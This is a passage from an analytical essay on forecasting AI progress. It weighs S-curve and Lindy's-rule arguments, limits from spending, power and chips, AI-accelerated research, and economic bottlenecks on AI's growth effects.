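Modis also insists that an S-curve forecast assumes people will keep doing the kinds of things they did while the data were collected. When marketers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened before. They said many times, so he told them the forecast already allowed for it. AI developers introduced reasoning during the period that METR's data cover. By Modis's standard, further inventions of that kind are business as usual, so anyone who forecasts a plateau unless a breakthrough comes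 is assuming that developers will stop making them.

### Counting famous AI systems

Jin and colleagues estimated the ceiling from a much longer record, the number of well-known AI systems that had appeared by each year from 1950 to 2023. They fitted the sum of three S-curves, one for each wave of AI research. The fitted ceilings are 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. The third wave, based on deep learning, has its midpoint in 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts a fourth. A separate fit to the number of AI papers gave a similar midpoint. They conclude that a technological singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people in every respect, is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

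This doesn't follow, because they counted systems without measuring what they could do. If a few companies each released one extraordinary system a year, the count would grow slowly while capability rose quickly. Their forecast for 2040 is about twice as many famous systems as in 2023, which is compatible with almost any level of ability.

The fit also illustrates the problems Modis describes. The data stop in 2023, before the third wave's estimated midpoint, so they cover less than half of that wave even if its ceiling is right. The fit to papers on language puts their fastest growth in early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. That is hard to reconcile with what Jin and colleagues call the explosive spread of large language models.

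The three-wave curve fits the count far better than a simple exponential. It scores 168.6, against 443.7 for the exponential, on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters and where lower is better. But a formula best known from studies of financial bubbles scores 168.9. The 0.3 difference between these two curves is too small to favour either, so the good fit is poor evidence that AI progress consists of S-curves. Jin and colleagues also expect new breakthroughs before the third wave runs out, as happened with the previous two. If they are right, growth will continue after the third wave fades, which they forecast for the late 2030s.

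### Scores that have to flatten

The percentage of questions answered correctly can't go above 100, so a test score must flatten however fast the ability behind it grows. Ge and colleagues make this point to explain why METR needed a measure without an upper limit.

METR's own equation shows exactly how the flattening happens. If p is the chance that a system with horizon h succeeds on a task of length t, the equation becomes

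ln(p / (1 − p)) = β log₂(h/t).

If h doubles at regular intervals, the right-hand side rises in a straight line over time. The success rate p then follows a logistic curve, although the horizon is growing exponentially. Consider a test made up entirely of one-hour tasks, with β at 0.56 as for GPT-5:

| Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes | 10% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 16 hours | 90% |
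| 256 hours | 99% |

The horizon doubles four times from each row to the next, while the score rises by 40 points, then another 40, then 9. The scores have an inflection point when the horizon reaches one hour, but its date depends on how hard the test's designers made the tasks. With eight-hour tasks, it would come three doublings later. Someone who saw only the scores might mistake the inflection point for a peak in progress.

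The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, on a corrected version of the set. If the score followed a logistic curve, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems doubled about every six weeks and growth peaked in January 2026. The score can rise only 2.4 points further, so the curve must flatten even if systems become a thousand times better at mathematics. Before the test saturated, critics could have pointed to the low scores and enthusiasts to the steep rise, but neither can learn much from it once it has saturated.

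### Slowdowns that failed to come, and some that came

Astral Codex Ten ranks forecasts of solar power second in its hall of fame. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook projected that new installations would level off, but they kept growing at much the same rate. United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates rank third. They repeatedly showed the fall about to flatten, but it continued in country after country.

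These examples show that experts can keep predicting a slowdown too soon, but not that they usually do. Alexander picked them because they were failures. One long trend can also produce many failed forecasts. If solar power grows steadily for 20 years and an agency forecasts a levelling-off every year, it is wrong 20 times about a single trend. Measuring how often such forecasts fail would require choosing a set of trends without knowing how they turned out, then comparing forecasts made partway through each with what happened.

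Some trends have flattened. The airspeed record climbed through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, each of which improved quickly before reaching its limits. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, a record that still stands. Alexander says that South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling in 2025, so the levelling-off that the United Nations expected may finally have happened there. Progress in computer chips also slowed at the end of each wave that Burg and Ausubel identified. Modis's forecast for Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low, but it was more accurate than an exponential that never slowed would have been.

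The airspeed record shows how hard it is to predict a lasting slowdown from the curve alone. Growth had flattened at the end of earlier engine generations, but each time a new kind of engine restarted it, and the last flattening looked no different in the data. Alexander suggests that a good engineer could have calculated where the last engines would reach their limit, and a good economist could have seen that no country had reason to pay for something faster. Early case counts in an epidemic are similarly a poor guide to the final total, but a forecaster who knows how fast the disease spreads, how quickly people recover and how many can catch it can estimate when cases will level off.

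### Lindy's rule

AI forecasters know how companies build data centres and what the centres cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of data, or why more computing keeps producing better systems. Alexander suggests that anyone who distrusts detailed models of AI progress fall back on Lindy's rule, the rule that a process whose workings are unknown will last about as long again as it already has.

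He illustrates it with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect only the more recent one to erupt within the hour, because arriving in the last hour of a 100,000-year wait would be a remarkable coincidence.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott set out the reasoning behind the rule in a 1993 article in *Nature*. Suppose we come across a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed, u, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend is a years old, its whole life is a/u years. It will last at least x more years if a/u is at least a + x, which means that u is at most a/(a + x). The probability of this is

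P(at least x more years) = a / (a + x).

Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, when many people think the era of ever-larger models began, so the trend is seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78 percent. That leaves a 22 percent chance that it ends sooner, which is the figure he gives.

The median remaining time is seven years, because 7/(7 + 7) is one half. The rule holds for this median, although Alexander words it as applying "on average". The average remaining time is infinite, because the formula does not make very long durations unlikely enough to keep it finite. The formula gives the trend a 10 percent chance of lasting at least another 63 years and a 1 percent chance of lasting at least another 693. Gott's 95 percent range, which runs from 1/39 of the age to 39 times the age, puts the end of the AI trend anywhere from about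 two months to 273 years away.

The formula does give a probability for the premise missing from the slogan, even though this range is useless for naming a year. If AI needs 3.4 more doublings of 131 days each, or 1.2 years, to reach month-long tasks, the chance that the trend ends first is about 15 percent. For year-long tasks, which need 7 doublings, or 2.5 years, the chance is about 26 percent. So a critic who thinks the trend will probably end early needs evidence beyond the fact that trends end.

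### Objections to the rule

People who write about AI trends take an interest because the trend has become impressive, so they don't observe it at a random moment. If many more people study AI late in the trend than early in it, a typical forecaster is closer to the end than the rule assumes, and 22 percent is too low. The same formula can be derived without random arrival, by assuming that trends break at some constant but unknown rate and that every rate seemed equally likely before we had any data. After a years without a break, the chance of x more years is again a/(a + x). This derivation makes an assumption about how trends break instead of one about the observer, and neither assumption has much support in the case of AI.

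The start date matters more. Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary choice, and other dates are easy to defend:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 12% |
| GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| The era of larger models, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| METR's faster doublings, from 2024 | 2.4 years | 45% |
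| First systems trained to reason, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% |

Alexander's wording supports one of the later dates. He says the time until a trend changes shape should be about equal to the time since it last changed. If the faster doublings that METR measured from 2024 were a real change, the present trend is only about two and a half years old.

Unlike the geyser, which can only erupt, growth in AI can either slow or accelerate, and the rule gives a single probability for both. Critics who rely on the 22 percent would have to exclude the cases in which AI research speeds itself up. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in pace after October 2025, the trend may already have accelerated.

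Finally, the rule is meant for people who know nothing about what drives a trend, and everyone who follows AI knows something about what drives it. Alexander agrees and says that understanding the process is always the better method. By his account, the forecasters who have studied AI's inputs most closely think developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years, which makes a change within two years less likely than the rule suggests. The Indian Express reports that METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic. Likewise, someone who knows that a shortage will begin in 2027 should base their forecast on the shortage instead of the rule's 22 percent.

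Alexander uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof. A critic who says that AI will never reach some alarming level must either explain what will stop it or accept Lindy's rule as the default. That demand is fair, but it applies equally to forecasters who extend the exponential. The rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 42 percent chance of changing within five years, so anyone who treats five more years of steady doubling as nearly certain must explain what will sustain it.

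## Limits on money, power, chips and matter

A forecaster who knows what growth depends on can look for its limit in those inputs instead of in the growth curve. Physics limits the energy and matter that any economy can use, and the size of the world economy limits what companies can spend on computers. The physical limits are too far off to help date transformative AI, but at recent growth rates, spending on computers would reach its limit in about four or five years.

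### Ceilings centuries away

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year, doubling every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

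Some readers objected that growth needn't use more material, because people can keep finding more valuable ways to use what they have. Karnofsky responded in a sequel, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. The argument doesn't depend on the exact number of economies an atom can support. Growth by a factor of 3 × 10^70 takes about 234 doublings. If every atom could support a million economies like today's, growth could continue for another 20 doublings, or 700 years.

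The economy has grown by a few percent a year for only about two centuries, and on this calculation it can't keep doing so for much more than another 82, which is less time than people have been farming. Karnofsky concludes that growth will eventually stagnate, collapse, or speed up until it hits the limits. The limit on atoms doesn't show when any of these would happen. If growth at this rate were equally likely to end in each of the 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in this one would be about 1.2 percent. Karnofsky thinks a dramatic change this century is far more plausible than that, but he bases this on how growth has sped up over history, not on the scarcity of atoms.

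Continued growth would exhaust the supply of energy before the supply of atoms. A 2011 calculation on the blog Do the Math assumes that energy use grows 2.3 percent a year. At that rate, perfect solar panels surrounding the Sun would meet demand for 1,350 years, and the other 100 billion or so stars in the galaxy would add only 1,100 more. Waste heat sets an earlier limit on Earth. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, growth of 2 percent a year would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy. This limit applies to computing too, because computers turn the electricity they use into heat.

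Growth of 2 percent a year for 400 years is only about 11.5 doublings. If AI used a thousandth of the world's energy today and its use doubled every year, it would match the world's present energy use in ten years and reach the boiling level in about 22. More efficient chips would postpone this, and nobody expects growth to come close to that level. But AI's energy use can't keep doubling every year for even a few decades, although economic growth of 2 percent a year could continue for centuries.

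### This decade or much later

Some forecasters argue that transformative AI will arrive either within a few years or much later, because AI companies are adding computing power much faster than the economy can support for long. This rapid build-up may provide enough computing to make AI transformative. If it doesn't, growth in computing will slow and the remaining progress will take much longer.

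*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, June 2024) reports that over the previous year, talk in San Francisco had moved from $10 billion computing clusters to $100 billion and then trillion-dollar ones. Two more tenfold increases would bring the cost to $100 trillion, most of what the world produces in a year.

The argument assumes that AI progress depends on inputs such as computing, and that these inputs will soon grow more slowly. It also assumes that nobody knows how much computing is needed, so forecasters have to spread their probability over a wide range. If each doubling within that range is equally likely to be the decisive one, then

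chance of arrival in a year = chance per doubling × doublings in that year.

For example, suppose transformative AI needs up to 40 more doublings of effective compute, and every number in that range is equally likely. Each doubling then has a 2.5 percent chance of being the last one needed. In Epoch's data, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or about 3.6 doublings, which gives a 9 percent chance of arrival each year. If this pace lasts from 2027 through the end of 2030, the total chance reaches 36 percent. If growth then drops to one doubling a year, the chance drops to 2.5 percent a year. The median arrival date is then 2036, and the latest is 2056.

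In the example, the yearly chance peaks this decade because the range starts at zero. If we knew that the first 20 doublings would not be enough, the same slowdown would rule out transformative AI before late 2036. So the argument shows only that a forecaster who gives the next few years a high chance should give each year after the slowdown a lower one. It doesn't show that AI will probably become transformative this decade, and even in the example the chance that it comes later is 64 percent.

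### When the money would run out

Spending figures give a rough date for the slowdown. In *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware reports figures that the Financial Times compiled on capital spending, the money that companies put into buildings and equipment. The four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before. At that rate spending doubles every 1.2 years. If world product stays at roughly $120 trillion a year, it goes as follows:

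| Year | Capital spending of the four companies | Share of world product |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.9% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 5.9% |
| 2031 | $12.5 trillion | 10.4% |
| 2035 | $123 trillion | 102% |

Spending would pass 5 percent of world product in 2030. A ceiling of 10 percent instead would allow one more doubling, which would take 1.2 years. If world product grew by 5 percent a year, the 2030 date would move back by only about four months. So spending can't keep growing at this pace much beyond 2030, even if the exact ceiling is uncertain.

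The growth rate is less certain, because it comes from a single year. If spending grew by 40 percent a year instead of 77, it would take more than six years to reach 5 percent of world product. The four companies also spend money on things other than AI.

Spending could also stop growing well below 5 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies pay for their expansion largely with investors' money. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, but their budgets depend mostly on what investors expect of them. If investors lost confidence when spending reached 2 percent of world product, it would stop growing in about 2028.

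If spending stopped growing, computing would still grow because chips keep getting cheaper. Hardware becomes 35 to 60 percent more cost-effective each year, so spending that rises 77 percent a year buys 2.4 to 2.8 times as much computing each year as the year before. If spending rose only 5 percent a year, it would buy 1.4 to 1.7 times as much. Computing would then keep growing, but it would double only about half as often, or a little less.

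### Shortages of chips, power and data

AI companies may run short of other things before they run short of money. Much of the growth in AI computing so far has relied on existing manufacturing capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year. Most went into video games, but manufacturers could easily adapt the chips for AI and switch other production lines to them. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. But manufacturers can only redirect a factory to AI chips once, so later growth will depend more on building new factories.

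Growth in computing capacity may already be slowing. A thousandfold increase between the start of 2022 and the spring of 2026 is a doubling about every five months, while an Epoch estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues has capacity doubling every seven months. But the two figures may count different chips, so the difference is weak evidence of a slowdown.

Electricity supply grows much more slowly. In 2024, Aschenbrenner described a scramble for every power contract and transformer still available that decade, and predicted that American electricity production would grow by tens of percent by the decade's end. That would be an extraordinary expansion of the grid, but a rise of 40 percent is only about half a doubling. AI's demand for electricity can keep doubling only while it is a small part of the total.

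Local opposition has blocked some construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that opponents forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Companies have cancelled $85 billion of projects over three years, about 12 percent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, so local opposition has not yet been a serious limit.

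Researchers disagree about how likely data is to limit AI progress. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If so, a shortage of good data would slow progress even if computing kept growing. Better filtering of the text that models first learn from probably gives only a one-time gain. But companies can produce more of the data used later in training, possibly with help from AI systems. According to another study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, most improvements in algorithms get more out of the same data, which would make a shortage less likely.

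METR found no significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the finding covers only the next 12 months. That period ends well before 2030, when spending would reach 5 percent of world product. METR also has little confidence in the finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

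### A forecast with slower computing

Slower growth in computing need not slow AI progress in proportion, because algorithms improve too. But *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) extends METR's trend using a model in which progress does slow in proportion, because researchers need computing to discover better algorithms.

The time horizon Y in this model depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

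Y ∝ (AC)^γ.

Algorithms improve at a speed that depends on E, the computing that researchers use for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If E and C both grow at a rate g, then

growth rate of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

The time horizon therefore grows half as fast if computing does.

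Whitfill and his co-authors tested the model on two families of AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes systems of several sizes trained with essentially the same algorithms, so differences within a family come mostly from training compute. They estimated γ at about 0.45, which means that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. On a logarithmic chart, the relationship was close to the straight line the model predicts, though it flattened slightly for the largest systems.

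Under OpenAI's own spending plans, growth in computing slows from about 2028. A projection based on those plans has AI systems reaching a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Higher thresholds are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after the slowdown. If the flattening is real, it would lengthen the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

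These dates are outdated because Whitfill and colleagues used METR's older doubling time of seven months. With the more recent estimate of 131 days, AI systems would reach month-long tasks in July 2027, before OpenAI's planned slowdown begins, so the slowdown wouldn't delay that milestone. They would reach year-long tasks in November 2028 without a slowdown, so it might delay that one somewhat.

The model also assumes that only computing limits research on algorithms. If human researchers are added to the model, halving the growth of computing still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent, instead of 50. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Critics of the now-or-much-later argument think something like this could happen.

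### Whether AI research can replace more chips

If AI systems can do AI research, they could keep progress going after spending slows. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this feedback would have to be to make progress accelerate without any growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their main calculation, it happens if the product of three quantities is above one:

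return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines researchers, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because both seemed to be tripling every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. This becomes 6.5 in the product because they use natural logarithms, so the product is above one if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

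Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is at most about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were probably too optimistic. Research also needs computing as well as labour, so making people four times as productive doesn't quadruple research effort.

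A loop below this strength can still speed up progress. If the product is s, the equations imply that AI's help eventually multiplies the growth rate of effective compute by 1/(1 − s). With s at 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, but halving the growth of outside inputs still halves the rate of progress. So even if AI has doubled a company's rate of progress, the company may depend on buying more chips as much as it did before.

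The loop could be stronger than this estimate suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient every year, rather than three times. With this figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But research inputs have also been growing faster, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

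An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the average gain over those eight would be 19 percent per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a gap of less than a factor of two. Noahpinion's summary of the debate, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, says Naam relies on diminishing returns, in which each speed-up requires exponentially more computing and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive.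 The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, thinks AI research resembles mathematics, in which AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems within a few years, so it could improve just as suddenly at AI research.

Even a loop above the threshold may not stay there. Suppose training has two parts that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that part's computing to zero would double overall efficiency, but there could be no further gain until someone improved the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also cite a study that found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many new algorithms help only very large systems, AI researchers could discover them quickly and still have to wait for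 enough chips to use them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, which is the best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. When METR included other developers' systems, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny is a minor site, but if its account is right, METR's finding is stronger evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic than of one across the field.

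Infobae also reports METR's cautions that Anthropic's index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. But METR thinks the pace could increase further as AI takes over more research tasks.

METR's finding is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' model, because progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. In the model, this could happen only if the compute used for experiments had grown much faster. Companies may have shifted compute from other uses to research, as OpenAI did for AI coding. If they didn't, AI labour has begun to do what the model assumes it can't.

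A new training method can also make progress faster without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability since 2023, apparently because of systems trained to reason. These systems started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other systems. The switch to reasoning began in 2024, so it can't easily explain why Anthropic sped up after October 2025. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

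Employees report much larger gains than METR does. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff said they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal system as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' method, that doubling would put the loop above the 15 percent threshold if the newer system scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. But METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them quickly in informal polls and an individual's speed-up is not a measure of the whole company's.

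The amount of code written is another indirect measure. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that AI coding tools had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), also thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

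OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of two- to four-hour research tasks and are far from doing the research alone. Anthropic is in a similar position. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. People still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant, so human labour could limit the feedback long before chips do.

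Forecasters did not expect AI to speed up research so soon. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR survey gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8 percent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's systems had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July 2026. Anyone who expects progress to slow with spending around 2030 therefore has to allow for AI doing much more of the research by then. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this help would not be enough to replace growth in chips.

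## When growing capability has a bounded economic effect

Even if AI capability reaches a forecaster's threshold on time, the economy may change much less than the forecaster expects. Output depends on more than the work AI can do. If the rest of production stays slow, output can approach a ceiling even while capability keeps doubling.

### One slow part sets the limit

Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

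speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose AI can do nine hours of a ten-hour job. If AI does its part ten times as fast as a person, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does its part instantly, the remaining work still takes a person one hour, so the job goes ten times as fast, and no further improvement in AI can shorten that hour.

An economy has the same limit if AI's work and everything else need each other. Let A be the work that AI supplies, B all other inputs, and output

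Y = 2AB/(A + B).

This is Amdahl's law for a job split evenly between A and B. When A and B are both 1, output is 1. If B stays at 1 while A doubles ten times, output rises only to 1.998, and it stays below 2 however large A gets. The first doubling adds 0.33 and the tenth adds 0.002. After that, output grows only as fast as B. Ten doublings of A at 131 days each take less than four years, but if B then grows by 2 percent a year, output takes another 35 years to double again.

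Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is zero if production needs the two in fixed proportions and infinite if they are interchangeable. The general formula, with equal weights, is

Y = (½A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

which becomes 2AB/(A + B) when σ is ½. (At σ = 1, it becomes the square root of AB.) Ten doublings of A, with B fixed at 1, have very different effects depending on σ:

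| σ | Output after ten doublings of A | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 6.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| Infinite | 512.5 | none |

The last row also describes AI that has learned to do B's work. Employers would then move AI to B's side until both sides, and output, equaled 512.5. Every further doubling of A would nearly double output, so the ceiling lasts only as long as there is something AI can't do.

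### Weak links in economic models

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI in research, they found that AI could in principle replace people in generating ideas and set off runaway growth, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold growth back. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Whatever machines make well becomes cheap and takes up a smaller share of spending, so work that improves slowly comes to dominate the economy.

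Charles Jones now calls the slow parts "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide which hypotheses to test. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines and computers apparently never changed that rate, as Jones points out in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Those technologies may have kept growth from slowing, and AI might do no more than that.

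Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of ½, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of GDP and prefer a σ of 0.3, so automating all of it would raise GDP by less than 20 percent. Conversable Economist reports that Jones's published essay gives a gain of 19 percent, with cognitive work making up half of all inputs. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

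These gains look small partly because the calculation leaves the replaced workers idle. If they moved into the remaining tasks and raised output there by half, the gain from automating a third of GDP would be nearly 80 percent. That would still be a one-time increase rather than a lasting rise in the growth rate.

Jones and Tonetti simulate long-run growth in an economy where automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. An earlier draft put the income gain at 19 percent. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones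 raised the 2040 growth figure to 13 percent.

If people must always do 5 percent of the tasks, even infinite productivity in the other 95 percent raises output only 3.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at their tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. In the simulation based on American business, nobody could tell from 75 years of growth figures whether the economy was heading for this outcome or for explosive growth.

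The simulations rest on weak measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated over the decades, a step they call "heroic". The computer-industry version also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so its dates for explosive growth may be too early even if the reasoning is right.

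### Thirty percent growth

Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model built on Cotra's, wrote a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI might push growth in world product above 30 percent a year by 2100, a rate that would double the economy every 2.6 years. His main argument is that more output once supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children. AI that could replace human workers would restore it, because an economy can build more AI systems as it gets richer.

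Davidson considers many objections, including that growth of 30 percent is far outside anything on record. He replies that growth rates have risen greatly before, and that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another rise. Another objection comes from a survey in which every expert was 90 percent sure that growth per head would average less than 5 percent a year up to 2100. Davidson gives this limited weight because nobody asked the experts about explosive growth or showed them how AI might cause it. He also considers whether a few tasks machines can't do would hold everything else back. He finds some of the objections partly convincing and concludes that explosive growth is "plausible but far from certain". He considers stagnation plausible too, because ideas are getting harder to find and slower population growth will mean fewer new researchers.

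A newer survey removes one of Davidson's reasons for discounting the experts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups to suppose that AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to Forecasting Research's summary of the same title, this scenario includes robots that can do every task in an automated factory. Economists gave it a 14 percent chance. Even if it happens, their median forecast for growth is 3.5 percent, compared with 2.5 percent overall, a difference that would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050.

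Doubts about the capability trend explain little of the gap between economists and AI forecasters. An excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) attributes only 5.2 percent of the variation in forecasts to disagreement about how capable AI will become. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. Economists could still be wrong about that, since none of them has seen an economy with such robots, and a forecast of 3.5 percent is close to the growth they have seen.

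A limited gain can also produce very fast growth for a while. At 30 percent annual growth, output rises 19 percent in eight months and tenfold in just under nine years. An economy that could become at most ten times as productive might therefore exceed Davidson's benchmark for most of a decade before it slowed. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

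### More code, few more releases

Software shows what happens when AI speeds up one stage of production much more than the rest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. With all the tools together, the changes were:

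| Stage of production | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 30% |

Four doublings in lines of code went with less than half a doubling in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work humans still do, such as reviewing code and launching products, and estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between AI and human effort. They also found that more new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise.

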